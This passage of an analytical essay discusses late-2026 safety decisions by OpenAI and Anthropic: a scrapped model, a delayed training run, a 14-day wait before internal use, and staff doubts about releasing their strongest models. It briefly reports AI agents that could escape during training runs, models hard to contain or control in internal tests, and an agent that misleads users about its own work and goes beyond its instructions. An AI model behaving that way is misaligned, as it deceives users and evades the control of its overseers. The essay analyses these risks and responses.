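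These measures could reduce OpenAI's own risk whether or not any rival copied them. Better isolation of the training system makes it harder for an agent to escape during a run, which cancelling a release or delaying use of a finished model can't do. OpenAI also lost less of its lead than one might fear, since it released GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting the large run.

Anthropic's delay is longer, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up about half that lead.

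But the training delay may do little to postpone dangerous AI. In its response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay.

If Anthropic delays a large training run by six weeks, the industry's progress can slip by only a few days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller models in the meantime, so the large run may go better when it starts, and other companies don't have to wait for Anthropic. In a hypothetical example, this continuing research makes up for four of the six weeks, and Anthropic is responsible for a sixth of the industry's progress towards dangerous capabilities. The delay then sets Anthropic back by two weeks and the industry by about 2.3 days.

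Postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days gives governments and defenders hardly any extra time to prepare. The delay could still reduce misalignment risk, because Anthropic could use the six weeks to make its own model safer. If that work cut the model's risk from 5% to 4%, and the rival risk stayed at 10%, the total risk would fall by 0.9 percentage points even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. Nobody outside Anthropic, and perhaps nobody inside, knows whether six weeks of alignment work can reduce the risk that much. Some of the time will also go towards protecting the weights from theft, which mostly reduces other risks.

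Rivals had little time to react between the announcement and early December. OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 Astra, and DeepSeek published its new risk policy three days after Amodei's essay, but neither company could have planned its move as a response. How rivals respond will be clearer if Anthropic extends the delay and they have to decide whether to start large runs of their own.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it internally for research to make later models more capable. He calls this wait experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

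During those two weeks, the new model can't influence its successors through that research, and Anthropic has time to look for problems. But the rule doesn't cover every internal use, and some problems take much longer to find. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some of the records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

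### Staff who doubt that their models are safe to release

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold and found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problems, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

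These employees can see test results that the public can't, so their worries deserve some weight. But they disagree about the remedy, and their concern is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. This view fits Anthropic's August report much better than the idea that deciding not to sell a dangerous model is enough to deal with it.

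Internal-only use would still keep such a model away from criminals and prevent it from harming customers directly. But it could also widen the gap between what the companies have and what outsiders can examine. Evaluators working inside the companies could partly narrow that gap if they have enough access and can publish what they find. The METR reviewers began their work before Anthropic announced its programme for such evaluators, and didn't have the access Anthropic promised under it.

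### Motives and missing evidence

The companies had commercial reasons for some of this caution. An agent that misleads users about its own work is a worse product, so OpenAI might have scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had not feared a catastrophe. Better protection for model weights protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. Holding back its strongest model may also have cost Anthropic little, since businesses were choosing cheaper ones. 吕 cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that the advanced Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of spending on Anthropic's models, and reads the August disclosures as a signal to investors that Anthropic was still at the frontier. Amodei announced the training delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. A reputation for caution might have helped the share price at that point, but slower progress might have hurt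 it.

A developer can also appear to be showing restraint when it is responding to outside pressure. US export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations only after the government approved it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious.

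If GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed people, scrapping it protected them even if OpenAI's motives were selfish. Motives matter more for predicting whether a company will hold back a model again when that means losing customers for a year instead of a few weeks.

We have no direct evidence that any of these decisions averted a catastrophe, and even a successful decision would probably leave none. Suppose releasing GPT-6.1 Astra had carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, and scrapping it cut that to 1%. The chance of an autumn without a catastrophe would have been 95% with the release and 99% without it, so the absence of one is very weak evidence that the decision mattered.

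We could learn more about smaller harms if OpenAI ran GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks in isolation and published how often each misled users or went beyond its instructions. Customers give these models a huge number of tasks, so even a small difference in those rates could mean many thousands fewer incidents.
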